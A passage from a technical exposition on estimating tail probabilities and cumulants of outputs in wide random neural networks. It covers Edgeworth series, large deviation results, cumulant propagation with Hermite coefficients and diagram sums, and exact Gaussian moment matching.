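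| With the skewness term | 0.00194 | $8.8\times10^{-7}$ | $-3.1\times10^{-7}$ |
| With all three terms | 0.00200 | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | $2.0\times10^{-7}$ |
| True value | 0.00200 | $1.6\times10^{-6}$ | $2.2\times10^{-8}$ |

The series is very accurate at three standard deviations. The skewness term raises the estimated probability by 44%, and the other two terms correct nearly all of the remaining error.

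At five standard deviations, adding the skewness term triples the estimated probability, and the $\lambda_3^2$ term is two-thirds as large as the skewness term. When successive terms are this close in size, the omitted terms are unlikely to be negligible. Here, the three-term estimate is about 16% too low.

The approximations are much worse in the lower tail, where the skewness term changes sign and makes the probability estimate negative. Adding the other two terms makes the estimate positive again but nine times too high. The plain Gaussian estimate is 13 times too high, because positive skewness thins the lower tail.

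### How far out the Gaussian estimate holds

The ratio formula also shows how far out the Gaussian estimate remains useful at a given width. Set a correction equal to 1, so that it matches the whole Gaussian probability, and solve for $x$. If the skewness is $c/\sqrt n$, this gives

$$x\approx\Big(\frac{6\sqrt n}{c}\Big)^{1/3},$$

which grows like $n^{1/6}$. If the excess kurtosis is $c/n$, the threshold is about $(24n/c)^{1/4}$, which grows like $n^{1/4}$.

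The constants come from two examples in earlier sections. A sum of $n$ independent ReLUs with equal positive weights has skewness $1.64/\sqrt n$. Over random weights, the output of a network with one hidden layer of $n$ ReLUs has no skewness and an excess kurtosis of $15/n$. For each example, the table shows the threshold at which the leading correction reaches 1 and the Gaussian probability of exceeding that threshold.

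| Width | Skewness $1.64/\sqrt n$: threshold | Gaussian probability | Excess kurtosis $15/n$: threshold | Gaussian probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.9 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 4.6 | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| 4,096 | 6.2 | $4\times10^{-10}$ | 9.1 | $7\times10^{-20}$ |
| 65,536 | 9.8 | $7\times10^{-23}$ | 18 | $10^{-72}$ |

The thresholds grow slowly with width, but Gaussian probabilities fall so quickly that a modest increase in the threshold extends the Gaussian estimate to probabilities many orders of magnitude smaller. In the kurtosis example, the estimate fails at around one in a million at width 256, but at width 4,096 it is good for any probability likely to matter. Adding layers lowers the threshold. For four hidden layers of width 256, again averaging over weights, the excess kurtosis is 0.24 and the correction reaches 1 at only 3.35 standard deviations, where the Gaussian probability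 is 0.0004.

For a fixed network with random inputs, skewness and excess kurtosis are typically both of order $1/n$. The skewness correction then reaches 1 at a threshold of order $n^{1/3}$, while the kurtosis correction reaches 1 at order $n^{1/4}$, which is smaller for large $n$. So as the threshold increases in a very wide network, the Gaussian estimate first becomes inaccurate because of kurtosis, even though skewness comes first in the series.

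At width 256, a second-layer neuron's skewness and excess kurtosis are comparable. The earlier estimate of its skewness was 0.025, and the terms that contain a single activation four times give an excess kurtosis of about 0.028. On its own, the skewness would double the Gaussian tail probability at 6.2 standard deviations, and the excess kurtosis would double it at 5.5. Both estimates leave out other terms of the same order.

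### An experiment with random networks

Wu and colleagues tested several estimators of the probability that a fourth-layer pre-activation exceeds 3 in random networks of width 256. They used 205 random seeds and grouped the results into seven bins by true probability, each covering a factor of 10. Their main method was cumulant propagation with $K=3$, which estimates third-order cumulants layer by layer from the weights. They limited Monte Carlo sampling to $N=5{,}695$ samples, which took a similar amount of computation.

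They also tested two hybrids, which sample the pre-activation and then extrapolate to the tail:

- Gaussian extrapolation estimates the mean and variance from the samples, then reports the probability that a Gaussian with these values exceeds 3.
- Cumulant extrapolation also estimates the third cumulant from the samples, then applies the same Hermite expansion of the threshold function as cumulant propagation.

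The error measure is the root-mean-square error in a bin divided by the root-mean-square probability, so guessing zero always scores 100%.

For probabilities below $1/N$, or about 0.00018, the methods ranked, from best to worst, as cumulant propagation, cumulant extrapolation, Gaussian extrapolation, guessing zero, and plain sampling. At probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$, about 2 in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%. It outperformed every alternative down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$, or about 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method did significantly better than guessing zero.

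Error in Gaussian extrapolation can come from noise in the sampled mean and variance or from the Gaussian assumption. To separate these two sources, Wu and colleagues took the mean and variance from cumulant propagation instead of from samples. The results were similar, so most of the error came from ignoring the third- and higher-order cumulants of the pre-activation.

A short calculation supports this. With $N$ samples of a nearly Gaussian variable, the standardized cumulant of order $k$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{k!/N}$. Multiplying by $x^k/k!$ gives the resulting relative error in the tail probability:

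$$\frac{x^k}{\sqrt{k!\,N}}.$$

Under a Gaussian, a probability of 2 in a million corresponds to a threshold about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. With $N=5{,}695$ samples, sampling noise in the mean causes an error of about 6% in the estimated probability, and noise in the variance causes an error of about 20%. These errors are modest, so a large error in Gaussian extrapolation must have another source.

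The same formula suggests why cumulant extrapolation does worse than cumulant propagation, even though both use a third cumulant. Noise in the sampled third cumulant alone contributes an error of about 54%, while the total error of cumulant propagation is below 30%. Sampling the fourth cumulant as well would add an error of more than 100%. Each additional sampled cumulant removes some bias but adds more noise. In the limit, keeping every term of the Hermite expansion and estimating each from the same samples gives the fraction of samples above the threshold, which is plain Monte Carlo sampling. Higher-order cumulants therefore help this far into the tail only if they are estimated more accurately than a few thousand samples allow.

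Cumulant propagation stops being more accurate than guessing zero roughly where one would expect it to become unreliable. A Gaussian probability of 2 in 100 million corresponds to 5.5 standard deviations. At that distance, an error of 0.03 in a neuron's excess kurtosis changes the estimate by about as much as the entire Gaussian probability. With $K=3$, the algorithm keeps only one summary number for all the fourth-order cumulants in a layer, so it cannot track how kurtosis differs between neurons. Wu and colleagues don't identify which missing terms cause the failure.

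The error measure penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 90%, while one ten times too high scores 900%. Zero scores 100%, so it beats any estimate more than twice the true value, even though an estimate ten times too high is far more useful for distinguishing a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk. A measure based on the logarithm of the probability would probably have ranked zero last. The experiment also covers only one width, depth and threshold, so it cannot show how the useful range grows with $n$.

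### Large deviations

The series breaks down in the far tail because it expands the probability itself. It is better to expand the logarithm. For any $t>0$, the indicator of the event $Z>x$ is at most $e^{t(Z-x)}$, so

$$P(Z>x)\le e^{-tx}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big].$$

Choosing the best $t$ gives the bound $e^{-I(x)}$, with

$$I(x)=\sup_t\big\{tx-\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]\big\}.$$

The logarithm inside the braces is the cumulant generating function, so $I$ depends on all the cumulants at once. For a Gaussian, $I(x)=x^2/2$. For a nearly Gaussian variable,

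$$I(x)=\frac{x^2}{2}-\frac{\lambda_3x^3}{6}-\frac{(\lambda_4-3\lambda_3^2)\,x^4}{24}-\cdots$$

Multiplying $Q(x)$ by $e^{x^2/2-I(x)}$ gives an estimate of the tail probability. For the sum of 400 exponential variables, stopping the series for $I(x)$ at the $x^4$ term gives $1.6\times10^{-6}$ above +5 and $2.4\times10^{-8}$ below −5. The lower-tail estimate is now about 10% too high instead of nine times too high, using the same two cumulants as before. The exponential factor is always positive, so the estimate also cannot be negative.

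Still further out, even this expansion needs every term. For a sum of $n$ independent terms, $\lambda_k$ is of order $n^{1-k/2}$, so $\lambda_kx^k$ is of order $n\,(x/\sqrt n)^k$. Once $x$ is comparable to $\sqrt n$, every order contributes an amount proportional to $n$. Large deviation theory deals with this range by finding the limiting function $I$ as a whole, without expanding it. A large deviation principle at speed $n$ states, roughly, that

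$$P\big(z/\sqrt n\approx y\big)\approx e^{-n\,I(y)},$$

where $I$ is called the rate function.

Several groups have recently proved large deviation principles for networks with fixed inputs and random weights. Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Gaussian Neural Networks*, covered bounded continuous activation functions at any finite set of inputs, and ReLU at a single input. Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, extended the result to all Lipschitz activation functions (those with bounded slope), including ReLU. Their theorem covers the network's entire output function on any closed, bounded set of inputs. *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026) covers convolutional networks.

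The proofs use the fact that a layer is exactly Gaussian given its random covariance $\widehat K$. At a single input, the rate function of the output is

$$I(y)=\inf_{k}\Big\{\frac{y^2}{2k}+J(k)\Big\},$$

where $J(k)$ is the rate function for $\widehat K$ to take the value $k$. An extreme output can come from unusual weights in the last layer, from an unusually large $\widehat K$, or from both, and the infimum picks out the most likely combination.

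For one hidden layer of ReLUs, with every pre-activation scaled to variance 1, everything is explicit. The formula for the ReLU generating function in Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi leads to

$$I(y)=\sup_{|t|<1/\sqrt2}\Big\{ty-\log\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt{1-2t^2}}\Big)\Big\}.$$

At width 256, an output of 5 has $y=5/16$, and the exponent $nI(y)$ is 11.3 instead of the Gaussian 12.5, so the event is about three times as likely as under the Gaussian. An output of 16 has $y=1$, and the exponent is 80 instead of 128, so the Gaussian probability is too small by a factor of more than $10^{20}$. An output this large is most likely to occur with $\widehat K$ at 2.1 times its usual value.

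For thresholds that grow with the width but more slowly than $\sqrt n$, Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi proved a moderate deviation principle, in which the Gaussian exponent $x^2/2$ is correct to leading order. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, where the Gaussian estimate failed at $n^{1/4}$, because the principle concerns the logarithm of the probability. Between $n^{1/4}$ and $\sqrt n$, the correction to the exponent is small compared with $x^2/2$ but large compared with 1, so the Gaussian estimate of the probability is wrong by a growing factor even though its leading exponent is correct. At $\sqrt n$, the leading exponent is also wrong.

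Moderate deviations can also be derived from bounds on cumulants. Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi considered using Hanin's cumulant estimates for this but concluded that they did not seem suitable. Hanin's theorem gives the power of $n$ for each cumulant but not the constant in front, and a tail estimate built from all the cumulants depends on how those constants grow with the order.

Depth makes the far tail heavier. For linear networks with $L$ hidden layers, Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026) found in *Beyond NNGP* that the rate function grows like $|y|^{2/(L+1)}$ for large $y$. Growth is linear with one hidden layer and like $|y|^{0.4}$ with four, compared with $y^2$ for a Gaussian. An intuitive explanation is that the output is a product of contributions from $L+1$ weight matrices, so each contribution needs to be larger than usual by a factor of only $|y|^{1/(L+1)}$. The negative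 log-probability of such an increase is proportional to the square of that factor.

Papagiannouli and colleagues also compared the theory with simulations of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, drawing 10 million networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256. The measured decay rates moved towards the predicted rate function as the width grew. However, 10 million networks are too few to estimate probabilities much below $10^{-7}$. This limit corresponds to a rate of about 0.5 at width 32 but only 0.06 at width 256, so at the largest width, where the theory should be most accurate, the simulation could check only a small part of the curve near the center.

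Because these theorems average over weights, they do not give the probability that one particular network produces an extreme output on a random input. For a ReLU network without biases, part of that answer follows from a simple scaling argument. Doubling the input doubles the output. Let $m$ be the largest output that a neuron gives on any input of length 1, and suppose $m>0$. An output above $x$ then requires an input of length at least $x/m$, and for standard Gaussian inputs

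$$\log P(z>x)\approx-\frac{x^2}{2m^2}\qquad\text{as }x\to\infty.$$

So the extreme tail looks like that of a Gaussian with standard deviation $m$, which generally differs from the neuron's actual standard deviation. The formula applies only when $x/m$ is well above $\sqrt n$, the typical length of an input. In that range, the probability depends mainly on the single worst input direction. Low-order cumulants do not determine $m$, and finding it requires a search over inputs.

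## Why nonlinear layers make cumulants hard to carry forward

We can compute the cumulants of one network's final pre-activations without sampling by starting at the input and updating the cumulants after each operation. For a standard Gaussian input, the only nonzero cumulants are the variances, which all equal 1. Matrix multiplication changes the cumulants in a simple and exact way, but the nonlinear function mixes cumulants of different orders, so no finite list of them is enough.

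### The linear step

Multilinearity carries cumulants through $z = Wx$ exactly. The earlier formula for order three extends to any order $r$:

$$\kappa[z_{i_1},\ldots,z_{i_r}] = \sum_{j_1,\ldots,j_r} W_{i_1j_1}\cdots W_{i_rj_r}\;\kappa[x_{j_1},\ldots,x_{j_r}].$$

The formula keeps the orders separate, so the third-order cumulants of $z$ depend only on the third-order cumulants of $x$. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) uses the same rule to follow the statistics of a dataset through a network.

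The difficulty with the linear step is the amount of computation it takes. The cumulants of order $r$ form an array with $n^r$ entries. Applying the formula directly means summing over $n^r$ old entries for each new one, which takes about $n^{2r}$ operations. Multiplying by $W$ one index at a time takes far fewer. Each of these $r$ multiplications produces $n^r$ entries, and each entry is a sum of $n$ terms, so the total is about $r\,n^{r+1}$. The table lists the figures for one layer of width 256, where a forward pass takes about $n^2 = 65{,}536$ multiplications.

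| Order $r$ | Entries | Multiplications | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 66 thousand | 1 |
| 2 | 66 thousand | 34 million | 512 |
| 3 | 17 million | 13 billion | 197 thousand |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 4.4 trillion | 67 million |

The order of the indices does not matter, so many of these entries are duplicates. Wu and colleagues calculate that avoiding the duplicates reduces the work to 7/18 of the total at order three and 5/32 at order four, but the work still grows as the same power of $n$.

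### How a nonlinear function mixes the orders

The simplest nonlinear function to analyze is $\phi(z) = z^2$. For a single neuron with cumulants $\kappa_1, \kappa_2, \ldots$, the partition formula gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean of } z^2 &= \kappa_2 + \kappa_1^2,\\
\text{variance of } z^2 &= \kappa_4 + 4\kappa_1\kappa_3 + 2\kappa_2^2 + 4\kappa_1^2\kappa_2.
\end{aligned}$$

The mean after squaring depends on cumulants up to order 2, and the variance on cumulants up to order 4. In general, a cumulant of order $r$ after squaring depends on cumulants up to order $2r$ before it. To find the exact mean after four quadratic layers, we would need the activation cumulants up to order 2 after the third layer, order 4 after the second and order 8 after the first. At width 256, the array of order-8 cumulants has about $10^{19}$ entries.

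ReLU is not a polynomial, so there is no highest order of input cumulant that affects its output. Fischer and colleagues point out that the mean and covariance after a general nonlinear function depend on input cumulants of every order. Higher cumulants in the earlier layers therefore matter even when we want only the final mean.

Any practical method therefore has to truncate the list of cumulants. This is reasonable in a wide network, because the higher cumulants are small. Fischer and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that classify handwritten digits. Means and covariances accounted for most of the processing in the internal layers, and higher cumulants mattered most in the first layer, which receives the images directly.

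### Why a Taylor expansion about zero fails

Fischer and colleagues expand smooth activation functions in a Taylor series at zero and track the terms with Feynman diagrams. Keeping only the first few terms replaces $\phi$ with a manageable polynomial, but in a wide random network this leaves an error that does not shrink with width.

To see why, take a Gaussian pre-activation with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and average the Taylor series term by term:

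$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)] = \phi(0) + \frac{\phi''(0)}{2}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{\phi''''(0)}{8}\,\sigma^4 + \cdots$$

The weights are scaled to keep $\sigma^2$ about the same size at every width. None of these terms contains a factor of $1/n$, so the later ones do not become negligible at any width.

GELU shows how badly this can go. Its mean has a closed form, which Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derive for any Gaussian input. With mean zero it reduces to the left side below, and the Taylor series gives the right side:

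$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\pi(1+\sigma^2)}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{3\sigma^4}{8} - \frac{5\sigma^6}{16} + \cdots\Big).$$

The series diverges when the variance is above 1. At a variance of 1, the true mean is 0.282, but the first five partial sums are 0.399, 0.199, 0.349, 0.224 and 0.333. ReLU has no Taylor series at zero because it has a kink there.

### How Hermite coefficients sum the constant-size terms

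The solution is to expand $\phi$ around the neuron's own distribution instead of around zero. Let $Y$ be a Gaussian with the same mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ as the neuron. For a smooth $\phi$, the $k$-th Hermite coefficient is the average of the $k$-th derivative:

$$\widehat\phi_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(k)}(Y)\big] = \sum_{d=0}^\infty \frac{\phi^{(k+d)}(0)}{d!}\,\mathbb{E}[Y^d].$$

The right side comes from expanding the derivative at zero. Because $Y$ is Gaussian, each moment $\mathbb{E}[Y^d]$ depends only on the mean and variance of $Y$, which do not shrink with width. A single Hermite coefficient therefore contains all the infinitely many terms that made the Taylor expansion fail.

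We don't have to sum that family to find the coefficient. Integration by parts gives two other expressions for it:

$$\widehat\phi_k = \frac{1}{\sigma^k}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(Y)\,\mathrm{He}_k\Big(\frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)\Big] = \frac{\partial^k}{\partial\mu^k}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y)].$$

The first one involves no derivatives of $\phi$, so it also works for ReLU. For a standard Gaussian, $\widehat\phi_k$ is $k!$ times the coefficient $a_k$ used earlier for the correlation map.

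For ReLU the coefficients have simple formulas. Write $\alpha = \mu/\sigma$, and let $g$ be the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi(\alpha)$ the probability that a standard Gaussian is below $\alpha$. Then

$$\widehat\phi_0 = \mu\,\Phi(\alpha) + \sigma g(\alpha), \qquad \widehat\phi_1 = \Phi(\alpha), \qquad \widehat\phi_k = (-1)^k\,\frac{\mathrm{He}_{k-2}(\alpha)\,g(\alpha)}{\sigma^{k-1}} \quad (k\ge2).$$

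The zeroth coefficient is the mean activation, and the first is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is active. For a preactivation with mean 0 and variance 1, the coefficients from $k=0$ to $k=6$ are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0, −0.399, 0 and 1.197. For GELU and tanh, Wu and colleagues approximate the averages with a weighted sum over 100 points.

### The diagram summation formula

Hermite coefficients take care of the means and variances, but we still have to account for covariances and higher cumulants. For $r$ pre-activations $Z_1,\ldots,Z_r$ and a polynomial $\phi$, Wu and colleagues prove that

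$$\kappa[\phi(Z_1),\ldots,\phi(Z_r)] = \sum_{k_1,\ldots,k_r\ge0}\Big(\prod_{v=1}^r\frac{\widehat\phi_{k_v}}{k_v!}\Big)\sum_{\pi}\;\prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa\big[Z_v : (v,w)\in S\big].$$

Each $\widehat\phi_{k_v}$ uses the mean and variance of its own neuron $Z_v$. The inner sum runs over diagrams $\pi$, which are easiest to understand as drawings.

Draw a circle for each of the $r$ activations and put $k_v$ dots in circle $v$. The pair $(v,w)$ labels dot $w$ in that circle. Now divide all the dots into groups. Each circle contributes a Hermite coefficient, and each group contributes the joint cumulant of the pre-activations whose dots it contains. The sum includes a drawing only if it meets two conditions:

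- It is connected, so we can get from any circle to any other by moving between dots in the same circle or the same group.
- No group of one or two dots lies entirely inside one circle.

For example, draw three circles with two dots in the first and one dot in each of the others. Join one of the first circle's dots to the dot in the second circle, and join its other dot to the dot in the third. The result is a V with the first circle at its point. It is connected and each pair spans two circles, so it contributes

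$$\frac{\widehat\phi_2\,\widehat\phi_1\,\widehat\phi_1}{2!}\;\kappa[Z_1,Z_2]\;\kappa[Z_1,Z_3].$$

There are two ways to choose which of the first circle's dots goes to which neighbor, and this cancels the $2!$.

Suppose we instead join the first circle's two dots to each other, and the second circle's dot to the third's. This drawing fails both conditions. The first circle is disconnected from the others, so the drawing's contribution to the joint moment is a product, which the cumulant subtracts. The pair inside the first circle is also a variance that the Hermite coefficients already include, so keeping it would count it twice.

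The V-shaped diagram shows how a nonlinear function creates new third-order cumulants. Write $C_{ij}$ for the covariance of $Z_i$ and $Z_j$. For three different neurons in a wide network, the largest terms are

$$\kappa[\phi(Z_1),\phi(Z_2),\phi(Z_3)] \approx \widehat\phi_2\widehat\phi_1^2\,\big(C_{12}C_{13}+C_{12}C_{23}+C_{13}C_{23}\big) + \widehat\phi_1^3\,\kappa[Z_1,Z_2,Z_3],$$

if the three neurons have the same mean and variance. For ReLU with mean 0 and variance 1, the two coefficients are about 0.1 and 0.125. The first-layer pre-activations are exactly Gaussian, so their third cumulants are zero, but after ReLU the products of covariances remain. Each covariance is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the new third cumulants are of order $1/n$. The next matrix multiplication mixes them, and the next nonlinear function adds more.

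With only one circle, the formula gives the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)] = \widehat\phi_0 + \frac{\widehat\phi_3}{6}\,\kappa_3 + \frac{\widehat\phi_4}{24}\,\kappa_4 + \frac{\widehat\phi_6}{72}\,\kappa_3^2 + \cdots$$

Integrating $\phi$ against the Edgeworth series gives the same result. For ReLU with an input of mean 0 and variance 1, the skewness term vanishes and the kurtosis term lowers the mean activation by a fraction $\kappa_4/24$. An excess kurtosis of 0.028, the rough estimate for a second-layer neuron at width 256, changes the mean activation by only about 0.1%, although it can double the probability of a rare output.

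The proof starts with powers of the pre-activations. We can expand the moment $\mathbb{E}[Z_1^{k_1}\cdots Z_r^{k_r}]$ with the partition formula in two ways, treating it as a product of $r$ variables (one for each power) or of $k_1+\cdots+k_r$ separate factors. Comparing the two expansions shows that the joint cumulant of the powers is the sum over connected diagrams. Wu and colleagues then collect the groups that contain only a mean or variance into Hermite coefficients.

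For ReLU the formula has infinitely many terms, and Wu and colleagues don't expect the sum to converge at any fixed width. They expect it to behave like the Edgeworth series, where a fixed number of terms becomes more accurate as $n$ grows. They have proved that this truncation works for polynomials, but they have not proved it for ReLU. One obstacle is that the ReLU coefficients have a power of $\sigma$ in the denominator, so they become very large when a neuron's variance is close to zero.

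The algorithm decides which diagrams to keep using the typical sizes of cumulants at large width. A group of $s$ dots contributes a factor of order $n^{(1-s)/2}$, or $n^{(2-s)/2}$ if it has an even number of dots in every circle. The size of a diagram is the product of these factors. When tracking cumulants up to order $K$, the algorithm drops diagrams of order $n^{-K/2}$ or smaller. With $K=2$, it estimates the mean of each activation as if the neuron were Gaussian. With $K=3$, it adds corrections for skewness and kurtosis.

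### The covariance of two ReLU neurons

The formula becomes much simpler when the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian. Only second-order cumulants are then nonzero, so every group is a pair. For the covariance of two activations there are two circles, and each pair has to join a dot in one to a dot in the other. Both circles therefore have the same number of dots, $k$. There are $k!$ ways to match them, which cancels one of the two factors of $1/k!$. With $k=0$, nothing connects the circles, so the sum starts at $k=1$:

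$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac{1}{k!}\;\widehat\phi_k^{(i)}\;\widehat\phi_k^{(j)}\;C_{ij}^k.$$

The superscripts show which neuron's mean and variance to use. Wright and colleagues had already derived this series, writing the coefficients as derivatives of the mean activation. Earlier methods approximated the covariance separately for each activation function or tracked only the variances. Computing $k$ terms for every pair of neurons takes on the order of $kn^2$ operations.

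For two ReLU neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$, the coefficients above give

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{r}{4}+\frac{r^2}{4\pi}+\frac{r^4}{48\pi}+\cdots$$

This series has the closed form $\frac{1}{2\pi}\big(\sqrt{1-r^2}+r(\pi-\arccos r)-1\big)$. This is the ReLU formula from the kernel recursion, up to scale and an additive constant, but $r$ is now the correlation between two neurons over inputs.

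At width 256, the correlation between two different first-layer neurons is typically about 1/16 in absolute value. The table compares this case with $r=1$, where the two neurons are the same and their covariance is a variance.

| Terms kept | Covariance at $r=1/16$ | Covariance at $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 0.015625 | 0.250 |
| $r,\ r^2$ | 0.015936 | 0.330 |
| $r,\ r^2,\ r^4$ | 0.015936 | 0.336 |
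| Exact | 0.015936 | 0.341 |

The first term is already within 2% of the exact covariance between two different neurons, and it becomes more accurate with width because their correlation shrinks. However, it is 27% below the exact variance of a single neuron at every width.

### The repeated-index problem

This error in the variances is enough to ruin the estimate. In a wide ReLU network, the first-layer pre-activations have variance 2, so the first term gives each activation a variance of 0.50 instead of 0.68. The next matrix multiplication does not average out the error, because each activation's variance is multiplied by a squared weight, which is never negative. The second-layer pre-activations then have a variance of about 1.00 instead of 1.36.

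The mean of a ReLU depends on the variance of its input, so the error spreads to the means. For a second-layer neuron with mean zero, the estimated mean activation is 14% too low. A third-layer mean is a randomly weighted sum of $n$ such estimates. Its typical error works out to about 0.08 for large $n$, so making the network wider does not reduce it. Sampling only about 160 random inputs would be equally accurate.

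The same problem affects higher cumulants whenever a neuron appears more than once, as in $\kappa[x_i,x_i,x_j]$. A link between two copies of the same neuron contributes a variance, which has constant size, so we can add any number of these links without making the diagram smaller in powers of $1/n$. Hermite coefficients don't remove these links, because each copy has its own circle.

### Power cumulants

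Wu and colleagues fix this by treating a power of an activation as a new activation function. The square of a ReLU, for instance, is another function of one Gaussian variable, so its mean is a one-dimensional integral. Subtracting the squared mean activation gives the exact variance, which is 0.341 for a standard Gaussian pre-activation. This value replaces the entire right-hand column of the table above. Because Hermite polynomials are orthogonal, the mean square of $\phi(Y)$ equals the full sum of $\widehat\phi_k^2\,\sigma^{2k}/k!$, including the terms a truncation would miss.

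For higher orders, the algorithm rewrites each cumulant with repeated neurons in terms of cumulants of powers in which every neuron is different. For example,

$$\kappa[x_i,x_i,x_j] = \kappa[x_i^2,x_j]-2\,\kappa[x_i]\,\kappa[x_i,x_j].$$

Power cumulants are cumulants of powers, such as $\kappa[x_i^2,x_j]$. The algorithm computes them with the diagram formula, using the Hermite coefficients of $\phi^2$ for the squared activation. Each circle now belongs to a different neuron, so every link between circles contributes a small covariance, and the sum can again be truncated safely.

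With $K=2$, the algorithm treats each pre-activation as Gaussian and computes the variance of its activation exactly under that assumption. For each pair of different neurons, it keeps only the first term of the covariance series.

### The extra trace when K is odd

Power cumulants deal with repeated neurons inside the nonlinear step, but stopping at $K=3$ would create a second problem by setting all the fourth cumulants to zero. When we average over inputs, the fourth cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times, such as $\kappa[x_i,x_i,x_j,x_j]$, are as large as the third cumulants we would keep. The problem does not arise in Hanin's average over weights, where every odd cumulant is zero.

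Keeping the full fourth-order array would defeat the purpose of stopping at three. Instead, for odd $K$, Wu and colleagues keep a single number from the next order, called the full trace. For $K=1$ it is the sum of all the activation variances. For $K=3$ it is

$$T = \sum_{i,j}\kappa[x_i,x_i,x_j,x_j].$$

One number is enough because random Gaussian weights have no preferred direction. For $K=1$, the variance of a pre-activation is close to the average activation variance times $\sum_j W_{ij}^2$, so we don't need to know which activation had which variance. For $K=3$, the algorithm replaces the fourth-order array with the direction-independent array that has the same full trace. After multiplication by $W$, this gives

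$$\kappa[z_i,z_j,z_k,z_l]\approx\frac{T}{n(n+2)}\big(M_{ij}M_{kl}+M_{ik}M_{jl}+M_{il}M_{jk}\big),\qquad M=WW^\top.$$

Because $M$ is close to twice the identity matrix, a single neuron's fourth cumulant is about three times $\kappa[z_i,z_i,z_j,z_j]$, the same ratio as in the average over weights.

The approximation leaves out most of the differences between neurons. One part of a neuron's fourth cumulant is proportional to $\sum_a W_{ia}^4$, which varies by about 20% from neuron to neuron at width 256. These differences shrink relative to the average as the width grows, so we can ignore them when the target error is of order $n^{-3/2}$. They may still matter for very rare outputs.

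### What happens without the two repairs

Wu and colleagues tested the two repairs by running the algorithm with and without them on random ReLU networks with four hidden layers and different widths. Once the networks were wide enough, the mean squared error fell in proportion to $1/n^K$ with the repairs but leveled off without them. At width 256, the version without the repairs was no longer competitive with sampling.

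Each repair matters on its own. With $K=1$, the algorithm tracks only means, so power cumulants make no difference and the test removes only the trace. The algorithm then uses a default variance of 1 for every neuron. With $K=2$ or $K=4$, there is no extra trace, so the test removes only the power cumulants.

### Exact moment matching

Covariance propagation can also be improved by computing every covariance exactly instead of cutting off the series. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) derives closed formulas for the mean and covariance of a layer's output, given any Gaussian input, when the activation is ReLU, GELU, sine, a step function or the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The formulas also cover residual layers, which add a linear function of the layer's input to its output and therefore need the covariance between the two. After each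 layer, the method replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the computed mean and covariance.

Kuang and Lin tested this on 36 types of random network with more than one hidden layer, at three input variances each. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The reference was a Gaussian with the network's true output mean and covariance, which they estimated by quasi-Monte Carlo. At the largest input variance, a typical competing method had a much larger error:

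| Competing method | Median KL divergence relative to exact matching |
|---|---|
| Unscented transform, 1995 version | 33 times |
| Linearization | 340 times |
| Unscented transform, 2002 version | 2,000 times |

Linearization replaces the network with its tangent at the mean input, and the unscented transform runs the network on a few chosen inputs. Both are crude when the inputs vary widely, so these large gains don't show how much exact covariances add to a good series approximation.

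A second experiment is more informative on that point. Kuang and Lin compared their formulas with the series of Wright and colleagues, cut off after one to five terms, on Bayesian networks with one hidden layer of GELU neurons. In the two datasets they highlight, the series became more accurate with each added term but remained less accurate than the exact formulas. They report about a tenfold improvement in KL divergence over an earlier deterministic method.

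Wide random networks are an easier case because different neurons are only weakly correlated. Wu and colleagues argue from their error analysis that using exact covariances between different neurons would have an effect of lower order in the width, and so would hardly change the mean squared error. The analysis does show that exact covariances would not make the error shrink at a faster rate as the width grows. The first omitted term in the covariance series is of order $1/n$, but so are the skewness and kurtosis corrections that any Gaussian method leaves out, and those errors would remain. Exact covariances could still reduce the error by a constant factor, and measuring that would require a direct comparison on the same networks.

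Kuang and Lin also prove an error bound for inputs with a small spread, not for wide networks. If the standard deviation of the input is proportional to $1/\lambda$, the error is of order $\lambda^{-4}$, compared with $\lambda^{-2}$ for linearization. The theorem requires an activation function with bounded derivatives up to fourth order, which excludes ReLU. It measures error by averages of smooth functions of the output, which do not include the probability of crossing a threshold.

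They give a simple example in which their own method fails. Let $X$ be a standard Gaussian, and let the hidden neuron $Y$ equal 2 when $X$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 if $Y$ exceeds 3 and 0 if it doesn't, so it is always 0. But the method approximates $Y$ by a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance, both 1, and therefore estimates a 2.3% probability that the output is 1.

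## Cumulant propagation through a whole network and its cost

Cumulant propagation estimates a network's mean output without running the network on any input. It alternates the linear and nonlinear steps, from the Gaussian input to the last weight matrix. It is useful only if it is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of compute, which it is in wide networks with few layers.

### From arithmetic circuits to neural networks

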